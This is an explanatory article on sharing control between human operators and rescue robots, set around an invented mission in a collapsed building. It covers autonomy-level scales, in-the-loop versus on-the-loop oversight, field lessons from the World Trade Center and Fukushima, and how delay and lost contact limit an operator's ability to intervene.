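# Sharing control between robots and human operators: in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision when autonomy changes during a mission

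## Robots, operators and levels of autonomy

Fire services, rescue teams and the owners of chemical and nuclear plants use mobile robots to look around and work in places where a person would be in danger or would not fit. A robot's operator is the person who drives, directs or supervises it, usually from a distance. On some missions the operator steers every movement, on others the robot does part of the work alone, and some designs alternate between the two during a mission. A robot's level of autonomy is how much of a task it decides and does by itself. In a system with variable autonomy, this level can change during the mission.

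*Athena* (2026), a paper on a tracked rescue robot, dates the first documented use of robots in a disaster to 1986, at Chernobyl, where they measured radiation and helped with the cleanup. For most of the time since then, operators have driven disaster robots manually.

### An example mission

Later sections will return to the following invented mission. A gas explosion has damaged a four-storey office building, and people may still be inside. One operator sits in a vehicle beyond the safety cordon with a laptop, a joystick and a radio. Three tracked ground robots, each with a video camera, a thermal camera and a laser scanner, enter through the lobby. A small drone inspects the upper floors through the windows and can fly up the stairwell.

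Somebody or something has to decide where to search. That decision depends partly on facts from outside the building, such as a caretaker's remark that the second-floor canteen was full. *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025) similarly notes that in real deployments, the choice of starting places depends on human expertise and on communication with other rescue teams as the situation changes. Decisions about how to drive around an overturned desk or up a staircase covered in plaster come every few seconds, and most mistakes only waste time. Deciding whether an image shows a person comes up less often but matters more. A warm grey shape under dust may be a survivor or a radiator, and mistaking a survivor for a radiator can be fatal. Finally, one of the robots may reach a room with a sagging ceiling. If it goes in, it may find someone, or it may knock a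 prop loose and cause a collapse that cannot be undone.

Under teleoperation, the operator makes all of these decisions and also drives the robot, which moves only in response to the joystick. While the operator steers the first ground robot down a corridor, the other two stand still and the drone hovers or sits on the ground.

Under directed autonomy, the operator sets priorities, regions or goals, and the robot works out how to carry them out. For example, the operator might mark the second floor on the map, put the canteen first and exclude the server room. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) uses the simplest version, in which the operator clicks a place on the map and the robot plans a path and drives there.

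Under full autonomy, the robots would divide the building among themselves, judge which shapes are people, decide whether to enter the unstable room, and report the results to the operator. In *Trial by Fire*, an account of the robots at the World Trade Center, Murphy (2004) considered an extreme form of this, in which hundreds of insect-like robots would search rubble by themselves and report to one operator. Murphy judged it physically impractical and at odds with how rescue organisations work.

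### Ten levels and four functions

Many arrangements lie between the joystick and the swarm. The best-known attempt to put them in order is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The table paraphrases their ten levels as listed in Chiou's doctoral thesis on switching autonomy levels, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (2017), and applies each to the room with the sagging ceiling.

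| Level | Who does what | At the unstable room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job and gives the computer only the execution | The operator decides, then orders the robot in |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The software lists them: enter, look from the doorway, send the drone |
| 3 | The computer also recommends an option, which the human may ignore | The software recommends the doorway |
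| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not carry it out | The software settles on one plan, and the operator acts on it or leaves it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves | The robot waits at the door for a yes |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and gives the human ample warning to stop it | The robot signals that it will enter in thirty seconds |
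| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | The robot enters, then reports |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only on request | The operator finds out by asking |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report it | The operator may or may not hear of it |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | The robot may enter or stay out, and may or may not report |

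The steps between levels differ in how much they change the robot's behavior. If the operator doesn't respond, the robot stays at the door at level 5 but goes in at level 6. This is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, which the next section discusses. From level 7 to level 9, the robot behaves the same way in the room, and only the operator's knowledge of what it does changes.

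The scale also grades how a robot chooses an action, performs it and tells the human about it, but barely covers how the robot collects and interprets data. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can have a low or high degree of automation, independently of the others.

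A robot can have different levels of autonomy for different functions, so saying that it "is at level 5" means little without naming the function. The second ground robot in the example gathers information almost entirely automatically, running its laser scanner and thermal camera without any command. Its autonomy varies even within analysis. The software turns the scans into a map automatically, but it only outlines warm shapes in the video and leaves the operator to say which are people. To choose the next room, the robot proposes one and waits for approval, which is level 5. After approval, it drives there unaided. Meanwhile, the first robot is under joystick control, so its autonomy is low for action, but its mapping continues exactly as before.

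Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging the level of automation for each function first by its effects on the people who work with it, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. They put people first because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an operator who no longer steers a robot has to monitor its steering instead, and monitoring can fail in different ways from steering.

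### Situation awareness and workload

Researchers mostly use two terms to describe the effect on the operator. One is situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around the robot, what it means and what is likely to follow. In the example, the operator has it if they know that the third robot is on the second floor facing west, understand that the dark line across the picture is a crack in a load-bearing wall, and expect the robot to pass under it in ten seconds. A remote operator has to work all this out from a camera that is close to the floor and has a narrow view. Chiou cites observations by Yanco and Drury that operators spend around 30% of their time getting their bearings instead of performing the task. Another study in Chiou's review traced every critical error at a 2002 robot rescue competition to some failure of awareness.

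Workload is the demand a task puts on the operator. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task they have just done, along with their effort, frustration and performance. A poor view raises workload because the operator must hold the building's layout in memory, and an overloaded operator has less attention left for the view.

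### Why operators kept the joystick

Both problems were clear at the World Trade Center in September 2001, the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. Rescue authorities called the robots out eight times between 11 and 21 September, and crews sent them into eight voids in the rubble over four of those shifts. By Murphy's figures, a robot spent less than seven minutes in a void on average. Crews usually used a tracked vehicle the size of a shoebox, attached to a cable. One person drove it while a second handled the cable, tugging it free about once a minute and helping the robot over obstacles.

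Operators drove every robot by hand. Murphy attributed this to the unexpected complexity of the rubble, the limits of the sensors and rescue workers' distrust of full autonomy. The models on the pile also had no interface through which a computer could control them. Engineers had written software that let one prototype detect that it had tipped over and right itself, but they could not easily transfer it to the prototype's successor, the PackBot.

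Hand driving went wrong in several ways. The robot spent about 9% of an average run stuck on top of rubble or in the wrong configuration. The one wireless robot lost its radio link seven minutes into its only run, and the crew lost the robot when its safety rope broke. The most troubling error was that task force members who repeatedly watched one video on site identified only one of the three sets of human remains it showed. Fire-rescue staff in Florida noticed the others later. Fatigue probably contributed, since the robot team had slept for only three of its first 52 hours, a figure Chiou takes from Casper and Murphy's *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (2003). Of the four functions, the one that failed here was analysis, and better automatic driving could have helped only indirectly, by leaving people more attention for the screen. Murphy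 suggested software that points out interesting regions of an image and leaves the detection to a person.

Ten years later, after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, radiation kept workers away from the reactor buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Asama (2021), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*, dates the first robot survey inside them to 17 April, when two PackBots measured radiation, temperature, humidity and oxygen. According to Chiou, the operators were plant workers with brief training and no previous experience with robots. One of them blogged about handling the controls in five pairs of gloves and reading the screen from behind a bulky mask, as IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* reports.

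In June the Japanese robot Quince, which could climb stairs, joined the work. NEI Magazine reported that its operators had two game pads and a screen with seven camera feeds, and that a cable linked them to the robot because radio did not reach it inside the building. On 20 October 2011 Quince finished surveying the fifth floor of Unit 2. Its cable snagged on the way down, and the crew had to abandon the robot on the third floor.

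Unlike the machines on the rubble pile in New York, the robots at Fukushima had some autonomous functions. Chiou attributes the decision to run them by pure teleoperation to distrust of autonomy in an industry where errors are very expensive. That caution is understandable, but operators also caused failures. Asama (2024), in *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*, lists misoperation among the direct causes of robot failures at the plant, along with lost communication and radiation damage, and recommends training and better interfaces to reduce it. The distrust did not extend to all work on the site. In June 2013 the construction company Kajima announced that driverless dump trucks were carrying radioactive debris from Unit 3 about a kilometre to storage, with no manual step in the transport. The trucks ran between fixed points on a known route, so it seems that operators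 relied on teleoperation inside the reactor buildings more because the interiors were unfamiliar than because of the radiation.

Distrust is only part of the explanation. After a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, a team had to use a robot to open a valve beside a reactor full of explosive gas, from more than 200 metres away. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Field*, report that they owned a sensor and computing module with assistance software for this kind of robot. A weak communication link is one of the best reasons to give a robot more autonomy, but this module needed Wi-Fi, which the team could not set up over that distance in time. Its housing would not have withstood the corrosive air either, so they removed the module and drove the robot manually. The robot opened the valve, but the short approach took ten minutes. The team thought automatic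 travel to a chosen point would have been particularly useful because they already knew where the reactor stood.

### The turn to variable autonomy

Chiou gives three general reasons why autonomy spread through warehouses and offices but largely did not reach disaster sites. Collapsed buildings are unstructured and keep changing, some of the work needs human judgement on incomplete information, and high-consequence industries are conservative. But teleoperation leaves a tired person to steer, search and report to colleagues at the same time, so field teams have commonly put two people on one robot, one to drive and one to interpret the pictures. The invented mission has one operator for four robots, so with joystick control alone, three of them would be idle at any moment.

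The argument for variable autonomy is that people and robots tend to fail at different times. Operators perform badly when they are short of sleep, distracted or cut off by a bad link, while robots perform badly when dust interferes with their sensors or the floor is unlike anything their designers planned for. If these failures seldom coincide, a system that can pass control to whichever side is coping should do better than one that fixes control in advance. In the example, the operator might drive the first robot over the rubble in the lobby, then let it explore a clear corridor alone while they study the warm shape on the second robot's screen. A weakness of this argument is that somebody must notice when to switch, and an overloaded operator may be the last to do so.

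Researchers use several terms for these arrangements, and use them inconsistently. *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* (Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues, 2024) groups shared control, adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy, mixed-initiative control and adaptive automation under variable autonomy. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) distinguishes three of these by who may change the level of autonomy: only the human in adjustable autonomy, only the machine in sliding autonomy, and either of them in mixed-initiative systems. Adaptive automation, a term from human-factors research, usually means that the system adjusts its level to the operator's state or the current demands. Shared control, in the narrower sense used in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), differs from the others because the level of autonomy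 does not change. The software blends its own steering with the operator's, for instance to keep the robot off a wall.

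## What separates in-the-loop from on-the-loop control

At the door of the room with the sagging ceiling, a robot at level 5 or 6 of the ten-level scale enters if the operator says yes and stays out if the operator says no. The two levels differ only when the operator doesn't answer, whether because they are busy or out of radio contact. What the robot does then is its default action.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define both kinds of control relative to a decision process, meaning whatever leads to an output such as an action, a recommendation or a classification. A person is in the loop if and only if no run of the process can produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process steps in. A person is on the loop if and only if every default run produces an effective output, but the person can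 intervene to prevent, modify or override that output or the process itself.

Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The word "effective" is meant to cover formal sign-offs. Suppose the robot has chosen its path through a doorway, but its motors stay locked until the operator presses a key. The choice has no effect until then, so the operator is in the loop, even if they press the key every time without looking.

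The ten-level scale ranks arrangements by how much authority the machine has, so the step from level 5 to level 6 looks like any other. Under the causal definitions, however, that step changes the operator's role in kind, from a necessary part of the process to an outside check on it. At levels 1 to 5 the operator is in the loop, because the robot doesn't go through the door unless the operator does something. From level 7 upwards, the scale doesn't specify whether the operator can stop the robot. An operator who sees a level 7 robot go through the door and has a stop button is on the loop. An operator who cannot affect the robot is neither in the loop nor on it.

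A mission log may not show whether the operator was in or on the loop. When an operator vetoes an entry at level 6, the veto is as necessary to that outcome as an approval is at level 5. Over the whole mission, however, an operator in the loop is necessary to every output of the process, whereas an operator on the loop is necessary only to the outputs they alter. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to find out what the robot would have done if the operator had not answered, which a log does not show if the operator answered every prompt.

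An operator may also watch a robot for an hour and never touch the stop button. The robot would have done the same with nobody at the screen, so the watching had no causal effect on its moves. Baum and Laux think the watching still matters, because the watcher would have prevented a bad move and, by choosing to leave the robot alone, certifies what it did. In their view, much of effective oversight consists of such attentive restraint. The argument assumes that the watcher would have noticed the bad move and could have acted in time, and either assumption may be wrong.

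### Live, delayed and advance control

On-the-loop control comes in three kinds, which differ in when the operator acts. In synchronous (live) control, the operator watches the robots work and can step in before a decision takes effect, for example by stopping the second robot as it turns towards a hole in the floor.

In asynchronous control, the operator reviews the robots' behaviour afterwards and can change only what the robots do next. For example, the operator might see in the logs that a robot kept mistaking hanging cables for walls, and adjust its settings before sending it back into the building.

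In anticipatory control, the person sets limits before the robots act. For example, they might mark the server room as off limits or forbid robots from entering any room whose ceiling has dropped by more than ten centimetres. Nobody then has to be watching when a robot reaches the door. According to Baum and Laux, a person using live or delayed control judges whether a given decision was acceptable, while a person using anticipatory control judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough.

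Every design choice limits what a robot can do later, so without a narrower definition, anticipatory control would include all of engineering. Baum and Laux count limits as anticipatory control only if they apply to a system already in service, suit a particular deployment and, most importantly, can be revised after someone sees how the system behaves. The off-limits server room meets these conditions, but a top speed that the manufacturer has permanently fixed in the motor counts as design.

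The boundary between live and delayed control is less clear. Control is live if the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes, so a review at the end of the hour can still count as live control with a lag. Baum and Laux give the example of decisions that a system releases only after a batch review, but this example fits poorly with their own definitions. If a batch of survivor reports cannot leave the vehicle until the operator has gone through it, the review is a gate, and the operator is in the loop. The review is a switch only if the reports go out at a set time whether or not the operator has looked at them.

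### One operator in several positions

Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show that one person can hold several positions at once. The car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It reroutes itself around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for the route. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, but a driver who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand has anticipatory control over them.

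The operator outside the damaged office building is in a similar situation. The table gives one plausible arrangement for each decision.

| Decision | Arrangement | If the operator says nothing | Operator's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the first robot crosses the lobby | The operator steers with the joystick | It stands still | In the loop |
| Which room the second robot searches next | The robot proposes a room and the operator approves it | It waits in the corridor | In the loop |
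| How the second robot gets round a desk | The robot steers and the operator can stop it | It drives on | On the loop |
| Which windows the drone inspects | The drone works along each floor unless the operator redirects it | It carries on | On the loop |
| Whether to report a warm shape as a person | The software outlines the shape and the operator labels it | No report reaches the rescue team | In the loop |
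| Whether the third robot enters the unstable room, at level 5 | The robot asks for approval | It stays outside | In the loop |
| The same decision, at level 6 | The robot gives thirty seconds' warning | It goes in | On the loop |

Requiring the operator's approval is not always the cautious choice. If the operator doesn't respond, a level 5 robot stays out from under the ceiling, but it also doesn't report a survivor.

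Before it prompts the operator, the software decides on its own which warm shapes to outline. If it misses a survivor under dust, no prompt appears, and the operator can correct the mistake only by spotting the survivor in the raw video. The operator is therefore at most on the loop for shapes the software ignores.

An Australian team had a similar arrangement in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as backpacks, ropes and mannequins representing survivors. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, explain that the final allowed 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, which left little room for false reports. The operator reviewed each incoming detection before deciding whether to submit it, and was therefore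 in the loop for reports. But the detectors could find enough objects only by raising many false alarms, and the full stream from several robots would have overwhelmed one person. For the final, the team added tracking software on the robots that sent far fewer candidates to the base station. The operator could still reject false alarms among these candidates, but could not catch objects that the robots never sent.

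The same operator was on the loop for exploration. The robots explored by default and bid against each other for tasks, while the operator could assign a task directly or raise a region's priority.

An operator can move between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control during a mission even when the decision stays the same. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a system of rescue drones under development with emergency responders. When a drone with low autonomy sees what may be a person in a river, it asks for confirmation before it starts tracking them. With higher autonomy, it starts tracking at once and asks for confirmation meanwhile. The request on the operator's screen could look identical in both cases, but the operator's answer decides whether tracking starts in the first case and whether it continues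 in the second. Operators can grant the drone more permissions as they come to trust it, or withdraw them in weather its vision software wasn't trained for.

The default action can change too. A drone with a low battery normally flies home. Agrawal and colleagues also discuss a man-overboard mission in which a drone has found someone and no other help is near. The software then switches off the automatic return, and the drone eventually lands on the water and serves as a beacon. The operator can switch the return back on, but if they do nothing, the drone follows the default set in advance by whoever wrote the rule.

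Under variable autonomy, the causal definitions also fail to classify some processes unless they are split into separate parts. For example, a robot might enter rooms by itself if its software rates them as safe, and otherwise ask the operator. The operator is not in the loop for the whole process of deciding whether to enter a room, because the robot enters some rooms without them. They are not on the loop either, because the process does not always finish by default. If the process is split by safety rating, the operator is in the loop for rooms rated as unsafe and on the loop for the rest, provided they can stop the robot. The safety rating is a further decision, which the software makes by default.

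### Older and rival meanings

Many people use these terms in ways that differ from the causal definitions, and several of those usages are older than the definitions. In control engineering, a loop is a circuit in which a sensor measures something, a controller responds to the measurement, an actuator makes a change and the sensor measures again. A thermostat completes such a loop by itself. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and closed-loop systems without one.

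That binary has no separate category for supervisors. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes the human in the loop as someone who supervises an automated process and handles its exceptions. It quotes Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes its own control loop. Many of these supervisors would be on the loop under the causal definitions.

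In its 2009 *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a long-range plan for drones, the U.S. Air Force expected people to move increasingly from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. They would still be able to override a drone or change its level of autonomy instantly during a mission.

The debate over autonomous weapons brought the terms to a wider public. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, divided robotic weapons into three groups. In-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons select targets and use force under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do both without any human input. Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively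 out of the loop. Its classification therefore depends partly on the quality of supervision, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate question.

The US Department of Defense issued its own policy in the same month, November 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the policy's semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", category covers weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected. This includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which use autonomous functions to reach the target, so an operator who makes only one decision, at the start, still counts as in the loop.

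Roboticists often expect a human in the loop to take part in everything the robot does. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) define a human in the loop as one who gives informed approval to every element of the robot's behaviour, as in teleoperation. A human on the loop supervises and intervenes when necessary, and a human off the loop is not involved. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, similarly describe the person in the loop as influencing every decision cycle, and warn that this can create bottlenecks. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends in-the-loop control for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and on-the-loop control where human decisions may be too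 slow.

These usages can give the same arrangement different names. Suppose the operator clicks on a room, the robot drives there by itself, and the operator can stop it on the way. A control engineer of the older school would say the operator is in the loop. The Pentagon's categories would also put the operator in the loop, if choosing a room is treated like choosing a target. In the robotics scheme, the operator is on the loop because they do not approve each movement. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has described even a human who gives an initial order as out of the loop. By the causal definitions, the operator is in the loop for the choice of room and on the loop for the drive.

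The robotics scheme causes the most problems when it applies one label to a whole robot. In the firefighting design of Verhagen and colleagues, the robot passes decisions that it classifies as morally sensitive to the operator and makes the rest itself, and the operator can intervene at any time. Verhagen and colleagues call this design on-the-loop, but if the robot waits for an answer, the operator is in the loop for every decision it passes on. The operator is on the loop for the way the robot sorts decisions, and Verhagen and colleagues list the risk that an overloaded or underloaded operator will miss a moral decision that the robot has kept.

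Machine learning has given "in the loop" another meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the current use of "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises action, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Someone who labels thermal images for next year's detector is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but does not control where a robot drives today.

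### The "humanwashing" objection

"Human in the loop" has so many meanings that applying the phrase to a system can reassure people without giving them much information. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this practice to greenwashing. They quote a typical definition that requires human input in the decision process only "at some level", and argue that the phrase implies safety while obscuring what the person does.

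Part of their explanation is that people confuse two kinds of loop. A colleague who keeps someone in the loop sends them news and normally expects no action. A control loop also carries instructions back to the machine. An operator who receives a level 7 robot's reports but cannot stop it is in the loop in the everyday sense but has no control over the robot.

Wilson and colleagues accept that a remotely operated robot can have a real human in the loop, because the operator's commands return to the machine that supplied the pictures. They mainly criticise deployed decision systems, whose results do not normally return to the sources of their data. A rescue mission contains both kinds of system. Steering is a true loop that runs from camera to operator to motors and back to the camera. Judging what a warm shape is comes closer to a decision system, since the result goes by radio to a rescue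 team. The paper's criticism therefore applies to image analysis, the task in which searchers at the World Trade Center missed human remains.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Department of Defense to drop the loop vocabulary, adds that the label depends on what the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes switching the system on and steering, but on the loop if it includes only the control of speed and distance. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of human involvement and leave out what people did at earlier stages.

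The causal definitions resolve some of these problems. Anyone who uses them has to name the person, the decision and the default, so a manufacturer who advertises a human in the loop must say what the robot cannot do without that person. Someone who only receives reports no longer counts as a human in the loop. Both descriptions of the driver with cruise control are correct because they refer to different processes. Anticipatory control also covers some of the earlier human work that DiNapoli finds missing.

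However, a manufacturer can choose to describe the most flattering process. It could truthfully say that an operator approves every mission, even if the robots then enter unstable rooms without further approval. The best protection is to check each decision separately, as in the table above, starting with those that could kill someone.

The definitions also don't measure the quality of a person's contribution. Baum and Laux note that someone who approves everything without thinking is in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may do better. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whose preparation and position allow them to monitor the system and intervene to reduce risk substantially.

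Supervision also depends on whether the operator can reach a judgement independently of the software. One operator may study the raw thermal image and disagree with the software's outline. Another may see only a coloured dot on a map and have nothing but the software's judgement to go on. Both can have the same approval button and the same causal role in the decision, but the second operator is a much weaker check on the software.

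Wilson and colleagues say the remaining question is what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse on decision tasks but better on creative ones. The causal definitions can establish that a survivor report needs the operator's approval, but a trial is needed to show whether that approval makes the reports more accurate.

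## Delay, lost contact and the time left to intervene

An operator on the loop can prevent harm only if a stop command takes effect in time. Suppose the second ground robot is driving itself down a corridor when a hole in the floor comes into its camera's view. The picture takes a moment to reach the operator, who has to notice the hole and decide to stop the robot. The command then has to travel back, and the robot has to brake. The veto works only if

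*video delay + time to notice + time to decide + command delay + stopping time < time to harm*

The time to harm runs from the moment the hole comes into view until the robot would fall in if nobody acted.

Say the five terms on the left are 0.5, 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 1 seconds, which add up to 5.5 seconds. If the robot travels at 2 metres a second throughout, the operator needs 11 metres of warning. In the dusty corridor the camera detects the hole at only 8 metres. The robot reaches it after 4 seconds, half a second before the stop command arrives.

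The 11-metre estimate is slightly high because the robot slows down as it brakes. With steady braking it would cover 1 metre in the last second instead of 2, but the operator would still need 10 metres of warning. Removing all delay in both directions would help little, because the operator would still need 9 metres, or exactly 8 with steady braking, which leaves no margin. Halving the robot's speed helps more, reducing the warning needed to 5.5 metres.

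In this example, the operator accounts for 3.5 of the 5.5 seconds. Varga and Haidegger (2026), in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, argue that current 5G networks can already meet the needs of most remote-control applications under favourable conditions, and they attribute the remaining bottlenecks to human factors. Conditions in a damaged building are rarely favourable, but the example supports their emphasis on human factors. The 3.5 seconds holds only if the operator is looking at the right screen. With four robots to supervise, they often won't be, and long periods of monitoring slow reactions further.

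A level 6 robot at the unstable room lengthens the time to harm by announcing its entry thirty seconds ahead. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the decision is. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the operator interface used by CoSTAR, a NASA-led team in the Subterranean Challenge. With an early version, the operator took roughly 90 seconds to review each object the robots reported. The team then put the images and the map in one window and added keyboard shortcuts, which made its target of 15 seconds achievable. For a judgement of similar difficulty, a thirty-second warning would be long enough with the later interface but not with the early one. The countdown should also start only once the operator's computer has confirmed that the warning arrived, because otherwise it can run out while a concrete wall is blocking the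 message.

### What an approval requirement costs

Requiring approval removes the operator's deadline for intervening. In the same corridor, a robot that needs approval before passing a hazard brakes as soon as its sensors detect the hole, stops within 2 metres and waits at a safe distance. A slow answer then delays the robot but doesn't cause its loss.

The robot won't request approval if its software mistakes the hole for a shadow. The designer can prevent this by requiring approval for every new stretch of corridor, whatever the sensors detect, but the robot will then stop more often. Each stop lasts at least 4.5 seconds, the sum of the first four terms. Twenty stops at that minimum take 90 seconds, which hardly matters. But if the operator is busy with another robot and takes two minutes to answer each request, twenty stops take 40 minutes, and a person under the rubble may not have that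 long. If the robot needs approval while it is out of radio range, it may wait indefinitely.

It therefore helps to ask the operator for decisions while the link is still good. In CoSTAR's system, the supervisor made a go/no-go decision before a robot entered the course, and the software carried out the rest of the deployment automatically.

### How delay affects steering

Joystick driving suffers at much shorter delays than most vetoes do, because the operator is continuously correcting the robot's course from an old picture. In early experiments with a remote-controlled arm, Ferrell and Sheridan found that people coped by making a small move, waiting to see the result and then moving again. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives a formula for the time such a task takes, which adds the delay once for each move and once more at the end. Opening a valve in 20 moves would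 therefore take 21 seconds longer with a one-second delay.

Later experiments looked for the delay at which continuous driving starts to get worse. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot along a route while software delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds. They compared each delay with the next one, 100 milliseconds longer, and first found a significant loss of speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings showed signs of higher workload between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so operators may be working harder at delays too short to visibly worsen their driving.

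Other studies put the limit in a similar range. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* found that completion time, crashes and workload did not differ significantly between delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds. It cites two earlier driving studies that found performance losses at 250 and about 300 milliseconds. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, found that collisions and steering errors rose when the delay exceeded 300 milliseconds. These thresholds are only roughly comparable because some studies delayed the commands alone and others measured the round trip.

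Chen's participants slowed down to keep control as the delay grew, but Lim and colleagues saw drivers speed up when it exceeded 400 milliseconds, putting arrival ahead of safety. A designer therefore can't count on operators to drive more carefully when the link is bad, and a speed limit that drops as the delay grows would be safer.

Delay also causes problems when the remote controller is automatic. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, had an automatic controller steer a simulated car at 30 km/h from delayed video. It completed every route at a video delay of 150 milliseconds but fewer than half at 225, and delaying its commands as well made the results worse. The car began to weave because the controller was correcting errors that had already changed.

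Giving the robot part of the control works better. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018), users found a delayed robot almost impossible to steer accurately by hand. When software blended its steering with theirs, they got through a doorway, though slowly. *Comparative Analysis of Model-Based Predictive Shared Control for Delayed Operation* tested delays of 2 and 4 seconds in a task of reaching for objects and recognising them by touch. Accuracy under direct human control started at 90% and fell rapidly with delay. In one mode that gave the robot part of the control, it stayed between 80% and 85%. The sample was small, and all participants experienced the delays in the same order, so practice may have hidden some of the loss of accuracy caused by delay.

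Half a second of delay in each direction therefore spoils joystick driving, but it uses up only one second of a thirty-second warning. The operator can still choose rooms and veto entries over a link that is much too poor for steering.

### Working over a poor link

DARPA designed both of its disaster-response contests to include poor communication. In the 2015 finals of the Robotics Challenge, robots had to drive a vehicle, open a valve, cross rubble and climb stairs while connected to their operators by a link with low bandwidth, long delays and interruptions. According to *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015), only three of 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, Team KAIST, had written its software for low bandwidth. The second-placed team, IHMC, let its operator take over when the robot was stuck or predicted a problem. MIT's operators could point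 to a lever and let the robot work out the movements.

Teams with more autonomous robots didn't always rank higher. MIT's highly autonomous robot came seventh, behind Team NimbRo, which came fourth with nine people and more direct control. The robots' bodies and hands also differed, so the contest was a poor test of autonomy alone.

In the Subterranean Challenge, rock and concrete blocked the radio signal, so the single supervisor could reach a robot only when a link existed. CoSTAR's robots extended the network by dropping a chain of radio relays as they went, which passed messages between the robots and the base. The supervisor could see signal strength on a map and order a robot to leave a relay at a chosen spot. A cable avoids the need for radio but can snag, as Quince's did at Fukushima.

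CoSTAR's robots also explored beyond the network and passed on what they had found when they reconnected. Kaufmann and colleagues preferred to send no more than six robots, partly because these bursts of stored data could exceed the available bandwidth.

A robot that works this way has to come back within range of a relay or another robot before the operator can see its findings. Suppose the third robot in the office building searches for ten minutes beyond the last relay and photographs a survivor in the first minute. If it finishes its search before turning back, the rescue team waits at least nine minutes for the news. It could instead turn back whenever it detects a likely survivor, but then it would also make return trips for false alarms such as warm radiators. Placing a second robot halfway as a mobile relay would avoid this choice but leave one fewer robot searching.

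### Choosing what happens when contact is lost

While a robot is out of range, nobody can approve or veto anything, so the robot takes its default action. The default can be one of four basic choices, each of which is dangerous somewhere in the building.

| Default action | Where it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A ground robot in an open, stable room | The robot blocks an exit or stands under a failing ceiling, or a drone's battery is running down |
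| Return | A clear route back and enough charge | Debris has closed the route, or it leads under the sagging ceiling again |
| Continue | An area without people, where mistakes can be undone | The operator was about to correct an error, or rescuers have since entered the area |
| Continue within limits | A long search beyond radio range | The building has changed since the operator set the limits, or the robot misjudges whether it is keeping to them |

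Stopping is often the cautious choice for a ground robot. But a robot that stops in a radio dead spot stays out of contact, and the operator may have to send another robot to fetch it. If a robot stops on the only usable staircase, a survivor may be unable to get past.

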